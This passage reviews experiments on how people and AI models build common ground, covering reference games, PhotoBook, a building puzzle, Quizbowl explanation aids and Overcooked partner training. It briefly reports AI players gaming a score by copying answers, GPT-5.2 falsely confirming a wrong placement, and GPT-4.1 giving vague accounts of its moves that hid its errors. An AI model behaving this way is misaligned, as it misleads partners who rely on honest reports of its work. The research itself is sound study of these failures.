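Only the human pairs became more accurate, while using fewer words. By the fourth round, they were right more than 90% of the time. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, the pairs started slightly more accurate than the human pairs but then lost 15.3 percentage points a round. Over three rounds, that would take a pair from 85% to about 40%. Pairs of AI players declined more slowly, from 92% to 77%, and used about 1,400 words in every round, roughly three times as many as human pairs used in their first round.

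The transcripts suggest that the AI director had two problems. It kept adding new details to descriptions that had already worked, so the pair never settled on a name. It also lost track of the target. In one game, the matcher spent two rounds asking about a pair of similar buckets and got the right one both times. In round three, GPT-5.2 described a basket shaped like a cat's head when the target was the bucket. In round four, it described a basket that the matcher had already placed. When the matcher pointed this out, GPT-5.2 replied that the placement was correct. An error like that can ruin a round even if both players understand the descriptions, so the fall in accuracy overstates how much they misunderstood each other's words.

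Pairs in which a person directed an AI matcher used the most words and turns in every round, and their accuracy didn't improve. In one transcript, the human director adopted a detail that GPT-5.2 had asked about, the "little feet" on a rabbit-shaped basket, and by round four had shortened the description to a front-facing rabbit with feet. GPT-5.2 confirmed the basket but added back the red eyes that the director had just dropped. The model didn't adapt to the person's wording even though it received everything that both players had written, while people could scroll back only through the current round.

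One line in the prompt may have made things worse. Before each round, the model read that the feedback from previous rounds showed "DIFFERENT baskets", but the same 12 baskets came back in a new order. Another line mentioned the new order, but a model that took the first line literally had little reason to reuse an old name. The instructions for people didn't contain the "DIFFERENT baskets" line.

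Zeng and colleagues then tried other settings, but only with pairs of AI players and at most two games per setting. One basket is worth 8.3 points in a single game, so small differences mean little.

| GPT-5.2 paired with itself | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning (main experiment) | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| No reasoning, simpler prompt | 100% | 83% | 83% | 75% |
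| Low reasoning | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium reasoning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| High reasoning | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |

Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground here because accuracy didn't rise steadily. That seems too strict, because a pair that starts at 92% or 100% has almost no room to improve. Notably, the steady decline disappeared once the model could reason, but the messages stayed long, at 1,100 to 1,800 words in the last round. Reasoning may have helped the director keep track of where it was without making its messages any shorter. No people took part, so these games can't show whether a director that reasons would also do better with a human matcher.

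Pairs of different models did much worse. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell to 50% by the fourth round, whichever one directed. GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 started at 25% in one arrangement of roles and 33% in the other, and never got above 63%. As with the Hanabi agents, good scores in self-play didn't carry over to cross-play.

### Tangrams with a person or with GPT-5

The mixed pairs in the basket game may have failed only because the AI lost track of the sequence. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used a simpler game in which the AI couldn't lose track of a sequence. Both players saw ten tangrams, and the screen marked the target for the director. The director sent one description, the matcher chose a figure, and both immediately learned whether the choice was right. They swapped roles after every turn and played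 50 turns, with each figure as the target once in each of five blocks. The AI player was GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, and 109 people completed the experiment.

Jones and colleagues measured reuse by comparing each description with the pair's previous description of the same figure. They divided the number of words that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. "Leaping dancer" and "the leaping dancer" share two of three words, so they would score 0.67.

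| Pair | Accuracy, start and end | Words per description, start and end | Overlap, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81%, 93% | 20, 6 | 0.23, 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56%, 99% | 58, 56 | Highest throughout, about twice the human figure at the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54%, about 70% | In between, about 30 at the end | 0.23, 0.30 |

The AI pairs did far better here than in the basket game. Besides having a marked target, GPT-5 could reason a little and got feedback after every choice, and either of these might explain the difference. The pairs' accuracy was low in the first block, so they must have learned something from playing together, but their descriptions did not become brief. This is weak evidence of a failure to understand, because extra words are no burden to a model, but in a mixed pair the human has to read them.

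The mixed pairs' poor performance is the more reliable result because it appeared in both experiments. One likely reason for it is that people and GPT-5 described the figures differently. Pairs of people used only an analogy, such as calling a figure an ice skater, in 68% of descriptions, compared with 5% for pairs of GPT-5 copies. Most of GPT-5's other descriptions listed shapes or combined shapes with an analogy. GPT-5 also made too little use of what had worked. Directors usually kept more of their wording if the last description of a figure had succeeded, but GPT-5 showed no significant sign of doing so when its matcher was a person.

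In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its messages very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its messages became as short as people's, and 59% of its partners thought it was human. The mixed pairs were slightly more accurate than with the original prompt, but they were still far less accurate than human pairs and reused less of their wording. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt were brief, consistent and very accurate.

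The researchers had refined that prompt by watching GPT-5 play with itself. They checked that its descriptions looked human, but only another GPT-5 had to understand them. Such a prompt could easily produce short names that work for GPT-5 but confuse everyone else. Jones and colleagues conclude that the ability to form conventions belongs to the pair, not to either player. An explanation therefore isn't adequate just because it sounds natural or is clear to another copy of the system.

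Training may do more than prompting. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment by Vaduguru and colleagues in which models trained both to succeed and to keep messages short developed conventions with people, although the model always spoke and the person always listened. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) trained language models on examples of people shortening their references. The models improved on tasks unlike the training data, but still formed conventions less well than people. Explaining the model to its partner might also help. Someone who knew that GPT-5 tends to describe figures by their shapes might write better descriptions for it and read its messages more easily. Neither Zeng's experiment nor Jones's tried this, so they show how mixed pairs perform without an explanation, but not how much one would help.

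### Good scores without common ground

A team can also score well for reasons that have little to do with understanding. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) found this in a game called PhotoBook. Each player sees three photographs and chats with a partner to work out which ones they both have. At the end of the round, both players privately mark each of their photographs "common" or "different". A team can earn up to six points a round, or 18 over three rounds. The researchers had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each play 50 games with a copy of itself, and compared these games with records of human pairs.

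GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 points, fairly close to people's 16.6. Its pairs used 800 words in about 15 long turns, while people used 338 words in 74 short ones. Its score fell over the three rounds, whereas people's rose.

Part of the AI score came from copying. There are only eight ways to mark three photographs, and in 56 of 150 rounds the right answers happened to be the same for both players. If both should answer "common, different, common" and one player reveals this, the other can copy it and get full marks without knowing which photographs match. In rounds where the right answers differ, copying loses points. GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 points more per round when the answers matched than when they didn't, while people gained less than 0.1. When the researchers warned GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses, its gap shrank to 0.26. People in mixed teams can also copy their AI partner, which is a central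 difficulty when a computer suggests answers to questions.

Imai and colleagues also automatically measured how closely each description matched its photograph, but this didn't predict success. People had the best scores and the descriptions that matched least, because they dropped visual detail once they had a name that worked. A less complete description can therefore be more useful to the partner who has to find the picture.

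Reused words can also mislead. Two AI players may use the same label because they settled on it together, or because any two copies of the model would have chosen it. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compares AI players with human pairs from 42 recorded tangram dialogues, and adds artificial pairs to separate these possibilities. It concludes that the AI players succeed and align their labels without forming the partner-specific agreements that people do. The high overlap between copies of GPT-5 in Jones's experiment could partly come from the copies independently choosing the same words, although their rapid improvement after the first block shows that a common vocabulary wasn't the only factor.

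### A partner whose work is out of sight

Most joint work involves more than naming objects. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a puzzle in which one partner must also act on the other's description. A Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces and tells a Worker how to build it on a board from a set of 24 pieces, many of them similar. The Helper can't see the available pieces, and the Worker can't see the target. After a practice puzzle, the pair solves four more that use the same target pieces in different arrangements.

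Forty people played with GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker. In half the pairs, the Helper could also see the Worker's board, and these pairs made exact copies of the target more often than pairs with a hidden board. Neither group improved significantly over the four puzzles, even though the puzzles reused the same pieces. The study included no human-human pairs, so the comparison with human behaviour relies on earlier experiments with similar puzzles.

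In those earlier experiments, people who couldn't see each other's work compensated by talking more and checking more often. The mixed pairs used about as many words with a hidden board as with a visible one, and they made fewer requests for clarification and fewer corrections. Judging from the logs, GPT-4.1 seems to have given people little reason to keep trying. When a human Worker asked whether a placement was right, GPT-4.1 answered that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece. In another game, a human Helper told it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to give the same correction again in the next puzzle.

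People did pick up one convention from the model. GPT-4.1 needed an identification number to move a piece, and as the Worker it often mentioned the number in its messages. Some Helpers began to use these numbers too, in instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". The numbers showed people part of how the system tracked the pieces, so they worked a little like an explanation. Nobody had planned them as one, however, or measured whether they helped.

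### Saying what the Worker did and when it is unsure

When GPT-4.1 was the Worker, its messages often didn't help the Helper spot a mistake. If the Helper asked for the pink piece and there were several, GPT-4.1 might place one and report that it had placed the pink piece. That sounds like acceptance in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's sense, but the Helper can't tell from it which piece is on the board.

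Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what a better message would do. They took recorded games in which the Helper couldn't see the board and showed them to 210 new participants, who took the Helper's point of view. At each selected move, participants rated how likely it was that the Worker had placed the intended piece. They then chose whether to proceed, have the move changed, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. The moves were the same for everyone, and each participant saw one of five versions:

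- the Worker's original message
- the original message with a precise description of the piece it had placed
- the description plus a hedge, meaning a phrase that expresses doubt, on some of the wrong moves
- the description plus the same hedge on moves where the model's own uncertainty was high
- the original message with a view of the board

This is close to the comparison with and without an explanation. The table gives the shares of wrong moves and of right moves that participants accepted. Its last two columns apply these rates to a Worker that is right on 53% of moves, as GPT-4.1 was across all the recorded games. A decision counts as correct if the Helper accepts a right move or doesn't accept a wrong one.

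| What the Helper gets | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves let through per 100 moves | Correct decisions per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% | 37 | 52 |
| Description | 57% | 79% | 27 | 62 |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves | 36% | 74% | 17 | 69 |
| Description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 50% | 60% | 24 | 55 |
| Original message and view of the board | 30% | 65% | 14 | 67 |

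With the original message, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A Helper who accepted every move would do just as well, with 53 correct decisions in 100. With the description alone, participants accepted ten fewer wrong moves per 100 and no fewer right ones, because they had something to compare with the instruction. They thought the Worker sounded just as confident as before.

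Adding well-placed hedges cut the number of wrong moves participants accepted to 17 per 100. Participants then judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board. The further fall in accepted errors, from 57% to 36%, was only narrowly statistically significant. The figures per 100 are also illustrative and not a result. Participants judged moves from the first two puzzles of each game, where the Worker was right only 36% of the time, and they might have behaved differently with a better Worker.

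The larger problem is that the experimenters placed these hedges knowing the answers. They hedged about half the wrong moves and none of the right ones, so a hedge always meant an error. A real Worker couldn't do this, because if it knew which of its moves were wrong, it could avoid making them. Participants didn't know how reliable the hedges were and still accepted 34% of the hedged moves. They also accepted fewer of the unhedged errors, 37% compared with 51% when they had only descriptions, so some of the benefit came from reading the descriptions more carefully.

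### Hedges from the model's own uncertainty

For a version that a real system could use, Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 in a separate request how probable each of the 24 pieces was as the intended one. They summarized its answer by the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of piece i. The entropy is 0 when the model puts all its belief on one piece and ln 24, or about 3.18, when it spreads it evenly over all of them. The researchers added a hedge whenever H was above 1.34, which is roughly the value for a belief split evenly among four pieces. That put hedges on about half of all moves in the recorded games.

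These hedges were hardly better than random ones. Of the 42 hedged moves in the experiment, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. Participants still took the hedges seriously. They accepted 49% of right moves that were hedged, compared with 87% of the same moves when they saw only the description. For wrong moves that the model didn't hedge, acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because the absence of a hedge reassured them.

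In the illustration, the Helper makes 55 correct decisions per 100 with these hedges, compared with 62 with the description alone. The evidence that these hedges do harm is weaker than the evidence that good hedges help. Participants given these hedges distinguished right from wrong significantly less well than those given the experimenters' hedges, but the difference from those given only a description could have been due to chance.

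The model's uncertainty could not be used to identify its errors, partly because it rose when instructions were vague but not when the target was surrounded by similar pieces. Poelitz and colleagues varied how specific the instructions were, and the entropy rose from 1.29 to 2.77 as they became vaguer. When they instead surrounded the target with similar pieces, errors rose from 19% to 50% but the entropy barely changed. The model tended to shift probability from the right piece to a similar one, when it should have split it between them, so it gave the wrong piece almost as much probability as it had given the right one.

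Newer models made fewer mistakes but had the same weakness. The researchers replayed the recorded instructions to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, giving each model the conversation so far and pictures of the pieces. The first two columns below cover the moves where a model placed a piece. In the second column, 0.5 means that entropy separates wrong placements from right ones no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

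| Model | Right piece | How well entropy identified wrong placements | Instructions answered with a request for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 0.55 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 0.60 | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 0.66 | 6.2% |

GPT-5 asked for clarification most often. With pictures, it asked about twice as often on instructions the recorded Worker had followed incorrectly as on those it had followed correctly. GPT-5.5 chose better when to ask but asked less often. With either newer model, a rule that hedged the more uncertain half of placements would still have hedged more than 40% of the correct ones. The 210 participants judged only GPT-4.1's recorded moves, and the newest model to play live with people in any of these experiments was GPT-5.2.

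Judging a recorded move is also easier than working with the Worker that made it. The participants' decisions didn't affect the game, so the study has no team score. In a live game, a Helper who catches a wrong placement still has to get the Worker to fix it. In the live puzzle games, GPT-4.1 sometimes ignored requests for clarification or failed to carry a correction over to the next puzzle. A better message might therefore let the Helper catch many errors, but the pair could still end up with the wrong pattern.

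## Showing a trivia player why the computer suggests an answer

People judging GPT-4.1's moves in the puzzle task accepted most of its wrong placements when they could rely only on its own messages. A quiz player whose computer teammate suggests an answer must likewise decide whether to accept it, and has only seconds to do so. Feng and Boyd-Graber proposed using such cooperative play to evaluate explanations.

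### Quizbowl with a computer teammate

A Quizbowl question is a series of clues to a single answer, ordered from hardest to easiest. Players see or hear it one word at a time. A player can interrupt at any point by pressing a buzzer, but then has to answer. The first right answer earns 10 points, and a wrong answer before the end of the question loses 5. If q is the chance of being right, an early buzz earns 10q − 5(1 − q) points on average, which is positive whenever q is above one in three. Waiting for another clue raises q but gives opponents time to buzz first.

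The computer teammate was a search program. It compared the words revealed so far with Wikipedia pages and old Quizbowl questions, gave more weight to rare words, and suggested the subject of the closest match. It updated its suggestions every four words, but only the person could buzz. Such a program easily recognizes a quotation from a poem, but people are better at wordplay and at clues that take several steps to solve, such as working out who preceded the Queen who pardoned Alan Turing.

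The screen could show three aids:

- a list of the program's ten best guesses, each with a score for how well it matched
- evidence, meaning passages from the documents that best supported the top guess
- highlights on the words in the question that matched the evidence

For a question about a river, the list began with the Congo at 0.199 and the Zambezi at 0.112. These scores aren't probabilities, but a wide gap between the top two usually indicated a confident prediction.

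The program's scoring was linear, so the highlighted words and retrieved passages produced the guess. Explanations of neural networks are usually approximations, so one may fail to help because it misdescribes the model. Feng and Boyd-Graber avoided this problem by choosing a model whose explanations were faithful by construction, so they could study only whether the explanations were useful.

Each of the three aids could be on or off, giving eight combinations, including no aids. For every player and question, the software picked a combination at random, favouring those the player had seen least. The 160 questions were new to the Quizbowl community. After dropping people who answered very few questions, the researchers had 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices hired on Mechanical Turk. The experts competed with one another, often with different aids on their screens, while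 each novice played without opponents.

The researchers then used a regression to separate the effect of the aids from skill and difficulty:

P(right) = baseline + player + question + combination of aids + buzz position + competition

The competition term applies only to experts and covers the number of active players and the accuracy of the best one.

### What helped experts and novices

Highlights helped experts more than any other single aid, and adding evidence helped them further. Evidence helped novices most, and adding highlights to it gave them no further benefit. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that experts know when they can safely look away from the question to read a passage. This may explain why experts benefited from the combination, but not why evidence helped novices most. One possible reason is that novices had no opponents, so looking away hurt them less.

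The ranking for novices is also less certain. They gave 600 answers, about 75 per combination, so an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of almost six percentage points, compared with about three for experts.

A bigger limitation is that players with no aids didn't see the computer's suggested answers. The list of guesses contains such answers and the evidence panel names the top guess, so a novice who did better with either might have needed only the answer. In the nutrition study, recommendations alone brought most of the benefit. The Quizbowl study compares several kinds of help, but for guesses and evidence it can't show what an explanation adds to a suggestion. This limitation doesn't apply to highlights shown alone, because they don't reveal an answer.

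The aids also changed when people buzzed. Novices waited much longer than experts without the aids, but with them they buzzed at about the same point as experts and were less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber concluded that novices trusted the computer too much, whereas experts could ignore its bad suggestions. The aids weren't simply harmful, since novices did get more questions right early on. The regression doesn't show whether novices gained points overall, because it compares answers given at the same position in the question and so leaves out the effect of buzzing sooner. Novices and experts also respond differently to explanations in Minecraft.

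One question shows how much depended on the wording of the evidence. It described an essay by a man who had refused to pay a poll tax because of the Mexican-American War, and the evidence was a passage about Thoreau refusing to pay a poll tax for that reason. Three experts who saw the passage correctly answered "Civil Disobedience" before the question was half over, while no expert without it answered correctly until 72% of the way through.

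The other question asked whose book first appeared with a preface by Andreas Osiander. The program correctly guessed Copernicus and retrieved a sentence saying that the preface to Copernicus's book was not by him. The sentence strongly supports the guess, but three experts answered something else, perhaps because of the word "not". The explanation was faithful to the program, which had matched the words "preface" and "book", but people read the retrieved sentence as a statement for or against the answer.

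### How accepting more answers can raise the score

An aid can improve a team's accuracy just by making the person accept more of the computer's suggestions. Suppose the computer is right with probability p. The person accepts a share a of its right suggestions and a share w of its wrong ones. After rejecting a wrong suggestion, the person finds the right answer with probability h. The team's accuracy is then

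A = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − w)·h

The first term counts the right suggestions that the person accepts, and the second counts the wrong ones that the person corrects. Rejecting a right suggestion always produces an error. If there are only two possible answers, h is 1, because rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one.

In the following invented example, h is 0.5. One aid is merely persuasive and raises both acceptance rates by 20 points. The other is informative and helps the person tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

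| Aid | Right suggestions accepted (a) | Wrong suggestions accepted (w) | Team accuracy if the computer is right 80% of the time | Team accuracy if it is right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 54% | 36% |
| Persuasive | 80% | 60% | 68% | 32% |
| Informative | 75% | 20% | 68% | 47% |

With the good computer, both aids raise the team's accuracy by 14 points. They differ only with the bad computer, where the persuasive aid lowers accuracy. In general, raising both acceptance rates by d changes the team's accuracy by d × [p − (1 − p)h]. A persuasive aid therefore helps whenever the computer is right more often than a person who rejects all its suggestions would be.

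None of the teams in the example matches the 80% that the good computer scores alone. To beat the computer, a person has to correct more wrong suggestions than the right ones they reject. With the informative aid and the good computer, the person corrects 8 wrong suggestions in every 100 questions but rejects 20 right ones.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports both acceptance rates from an experiment with 240 people. Participants judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right for 75% of the cars. One group saw only GPT-5.1's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with written reasons for all three verdicts.

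The group with the extra information was right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the other group. It accepted more of the AI's right verdicts (77% compared with 68%), but also more of the wrong ones (65% compared with 56%). If the AI were right half the time and people accepted its advice at the same rates, the advantage would almost disappear, with scores of 56.4% and 55.8%. Someone who accepted every verdict would have been right 75% of the time, more often than either group.

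Written reasons had a small benefit of their own, raising the odds of a correct decision by 16% across both kinds of display. This increase was statistically significant only in the planned one-sided test. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that the reasons helped people distinguish good advice from bad.

### Teams that beat both their members

A stricter standard requires the team to do better than either the person or the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance or synergy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked at earlier studies in which explanations had improved human accuracy. In almost all of them, the AI alone would have done better than the team. They couldn't make the comparison for Quizbowl because Feng and Boyd-Graber hadn't reported the program's accuracy on the questions in their study.

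Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people and an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Some teams got the AI's answer and a confidence score. Others also got an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a short argument about an LSAT question.

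On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Teams that saw the AI's confidence score reached 89%, and teams that also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer reached 88%. Teams did better than either the person or the AI alone in all three tasks, but no explanation significantly improved on the confidence score, even when an expert had written it. Highlights and arguments therefore added little to the score, but this doesn't mean that explanations are useless, because a confidence score is itself a simple explanation.

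For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining only the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This didn't happen with book reviews, possibly because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there. Of the participants who mentioned using explanations of reviews, about three in ten said that the highlights helped them read faster. Highlights may have helped Quizbowl experts in a similar way, which wouldn't require any understanding of the program.

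Other research suggests that it is unusual for a team to beat both of its members. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, measuring the differences between averages in standard deviations (Hedges' g). Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two members working alone (g = −0.23). Teams beat both members when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and did worse than the AI when it was better (g = −0.54). One possible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognizing when the AI is wrong.

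Synergy did not differ significantly between experiments with and without explanations. However, these experiments also differed in other ways, and the comparison could hide explanations that help only in some conditions. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and identified feedback as one such condition. When people got explanations and also learned the right answer after each case, synergy tended to be positive (0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). When they got explanations without feedback, it was clearly negative (−0.31).

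Only 24 results came from studies with both explanations and feedback, and no study assigned feedback at random. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their teams beat both the person alone and the AI alone, but the teams without highlights or arguments did just as well. Feedback may therefore teach people when to trust an AI, with or without explanations.

### Explanations from language models

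Language models can write fluent reasons for almost any answer, but this hasn't made their explanations more useful in decision tasks. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and got feedback. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations didn't significantly change people's accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and this increase seemed at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

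*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes another experiment, in which participants saw the AI's answer first and then its explanation. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation. Their confidence rose even though the explanation hadn't made them more accurate.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a brief explanation of each, on questions where the model had low confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose 17.4 points on questions the model had got right but only 5.3 points on the others, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Nobody saw the two answers without explanations, so it isn't clear whether the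 answers or the explanations helped.

The best results have come from evidence that people can check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people checking the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted relevant passages, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of its output. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure and less accurate than people.

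| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with nothing |

Quoted evidence was the only form of help that improved raters' accuracy when the assistant was right without lowering it when the assistant was wrong. The researchers then let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and used the majority vote of several people with evidence for the rest. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. In a later round, when the raters had become more skilled, evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the assistant's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate.

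A quotation from a website gives a person information about the claim itself, just as the passage on Thoreau gave players information about the essay. A better score is therefore only weak evidence that people understood their computer partner, as it is with translators that draw on their own knowledge.

### Quizbowl with language models

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, returned to Quizbowl with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In part of each game, the human players first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

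The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Someone who always knew which of the two AI teammates to follow would have scored 77.6%, so these teams did better than their members. The first answers earned no points, though, and players may have put less effort into them.

Every AI answer came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed. An annotator who watched the recordings attributed only 4.4% of decisions to the explanations, compared with 54.8% to agreement between the AI teammates and 35.0% to the players' own knowledge. Players tended to favour explanations with quotations and wording similar to the question, but the best signs of a right answer were coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question. Citing evidence from the question was the only feature that strongly predicted both players'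 choices and right answers.

### Whether trust belongs in the test

Researchers can design a test in which trust matters less. Narayanan and colleagues, whom Feng and Boyd-Graber cite, used tasks about aliens so that participants had no knowledge of their own to rely on. Feng and Boyd-Graber kept trust in their test because they consider it "an inherent part of the cooperation". They think a good explanation should be consistent and intuitive enough to convince people to use it.

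This is a good reply if the aim is to learn whether an explanation helps these people work with this computer. The sentence about Copernicus was accurate and supported the right answer, but it failed as an explanation because three experts didn't believe it. The reply is less convincing if researchers treat a higher score as a sign of understanding, since a persuasive aid can earn the same score as an informative one.

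Reporting acceptance separately for right and wrong suggestions would show the difference, but only if the computer makes enough mistakes. If it is right 95% of the time, 600 answers will include only about 30 wrong suggestions, and an acceptance rate near 50% for those will have a standard error of nine percentage points. Researchers testing a very accurate AI therefore need many more questions or extra cases that it gets wrong.

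## Playing Overcooked with an unfamiliar partner

Unlike the Quizbowl computer, which only suggested answers, an AI cook in Overcooked acts on its own, and the person has to work around it in real time. How much an explanation of the cook can help depends on what raises the team score. Most research on the game uses agents that explain nothing, and it shows fairly clearly what raises the score.

Carroll and colleagues built their version of the game in 2019 because they doubted that self-play would produce good partners for people. Agents trained by self-play had beaten human experts at competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players, and an agent that has only played with copies of itself has had no practice with people's habits.

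They designed five kitchens:

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Rough score of one person cooking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks collide in a small space | 73 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | The cooks have separate rooms, each better suited to a different job | 93 |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks block each other unless they circle in the same direction | 50 |
| Counter Circuit | Onions are a long walk from the pots, but a cook can pass them over a counter | 60 |
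| Forced Coordination | One cook can reach only the onions and dishes, the other only the pots and the serving counter | Not possible |

The scores are approximate. Carroll and colleagues discarded very poor games using cut-offs set at roughly what one person could earn alone, and the scores here are those cut-offs scaled to 400 timesteps. In four of the five kitchens, a cook can make and serve soup without help.

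### Training with a model of a person

Carroll and colleagues kept some of their recorded human games for the human proxy and used the rest to train an agent in two steps:

1. They fitted a neural network to these games, so that it predicted a person's next move from the state of the kitchen. This is called behaviour cloning.
2. They put the clone in the kitchen as a partner that never changes, and used reinforcement learning to adjust the agent's play until the pair scored well.

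The second step didn't work at first in most kitchens. The clone could earn points alone, so the agent left the cooking to the clone and never learned to play well. The researchers solved this by starting training with self-play and gradually replacing the agent's copies with the clone. The problem didn't arise in Forced Coordination, where an idle agent earns nothing.

For comparison, they trained some agents purely by self-play and others in a small population whose members played with one another. Both kinds scored very well with their usual partners and much worse with the human proxy. The agent trained with the clone did much better with the proxy.

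Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The clone-trained agent had the highest average score in three kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant when the analysis left out games in which people did nothing or mostly watched the agent and got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

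The advantage was also smaller with people than with the proxy, perhaps because people adapt. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with the person until the person gave way. In Cramped Room, the agents carried soup along the same path even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep clear. People could have learned about either habit from a short explanation before the first collision.

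Clones also miss some of the ways people divide the work. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, a 2023 paper, compared each player's share of the onions and of the deliveries, and found that the clones' games covered only part of the range found in human games.

### Training with many partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human model with a varied pool of artificial partners. Their method is called fictitious co-play (FCP):

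1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. They differ only in their random starting values, but this can be enough for them to settle on different habits.
2. Save three versions of each agent: untrained, about halfway to its final score, and fully trained. This gives 96 partners of varying skill.
3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent with one of them at a time, chosen at random.

The new agent learns a best response to the pool, meaning the way of playing π that maximizes the average score

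(1/96) Σ S(π, πₖ)

where S(π, πₖ) is the expected team score with partner k. The partners can't change, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the FCP agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a model that imitates human play. With a human proxy, FCP teams delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 when the training pool left out partially trained partners. Practice with less skilled partners seems to prepare an agent for people, who are often slower than a trained agent.

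People also preferred the FCP agent to the others. Even so, one participant complained about partners who "acted independently" and said they preferred partners who would let them hand over tomatoes and plates (this version used tomatoes instead of onions).

### Agents from 2025 and 2026

Later methods have raised scores further. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2025) divides the agent into two parts. A manager chooses the next sub-task from a list of 12, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and a worker handles the movement. This design is based on the idea that people also coordinate by sub-task and don't think about each step.

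They added this structure to a clone-trained agent and to an FCP agent, and tested the two pairs with 47 and 24 people respectively. In both cases, the structured agent scored significantly higher, by at least 18%. People also found it more understandable, although it gave no explanations. The structured FCP agent averaged 165 points per 400 timesteps with people, compared with 119 for the original FCP agent, but these figures come from separate studies.

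Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied partners by making parts of the game costly for them. In each round of training, the software picks a state of the kitchen and penalizes the partners for coming close to it. They must then find another way to make soup, perhaps by walking around the other side. The penalized reward is

r̃ = r − α / (d + ε)

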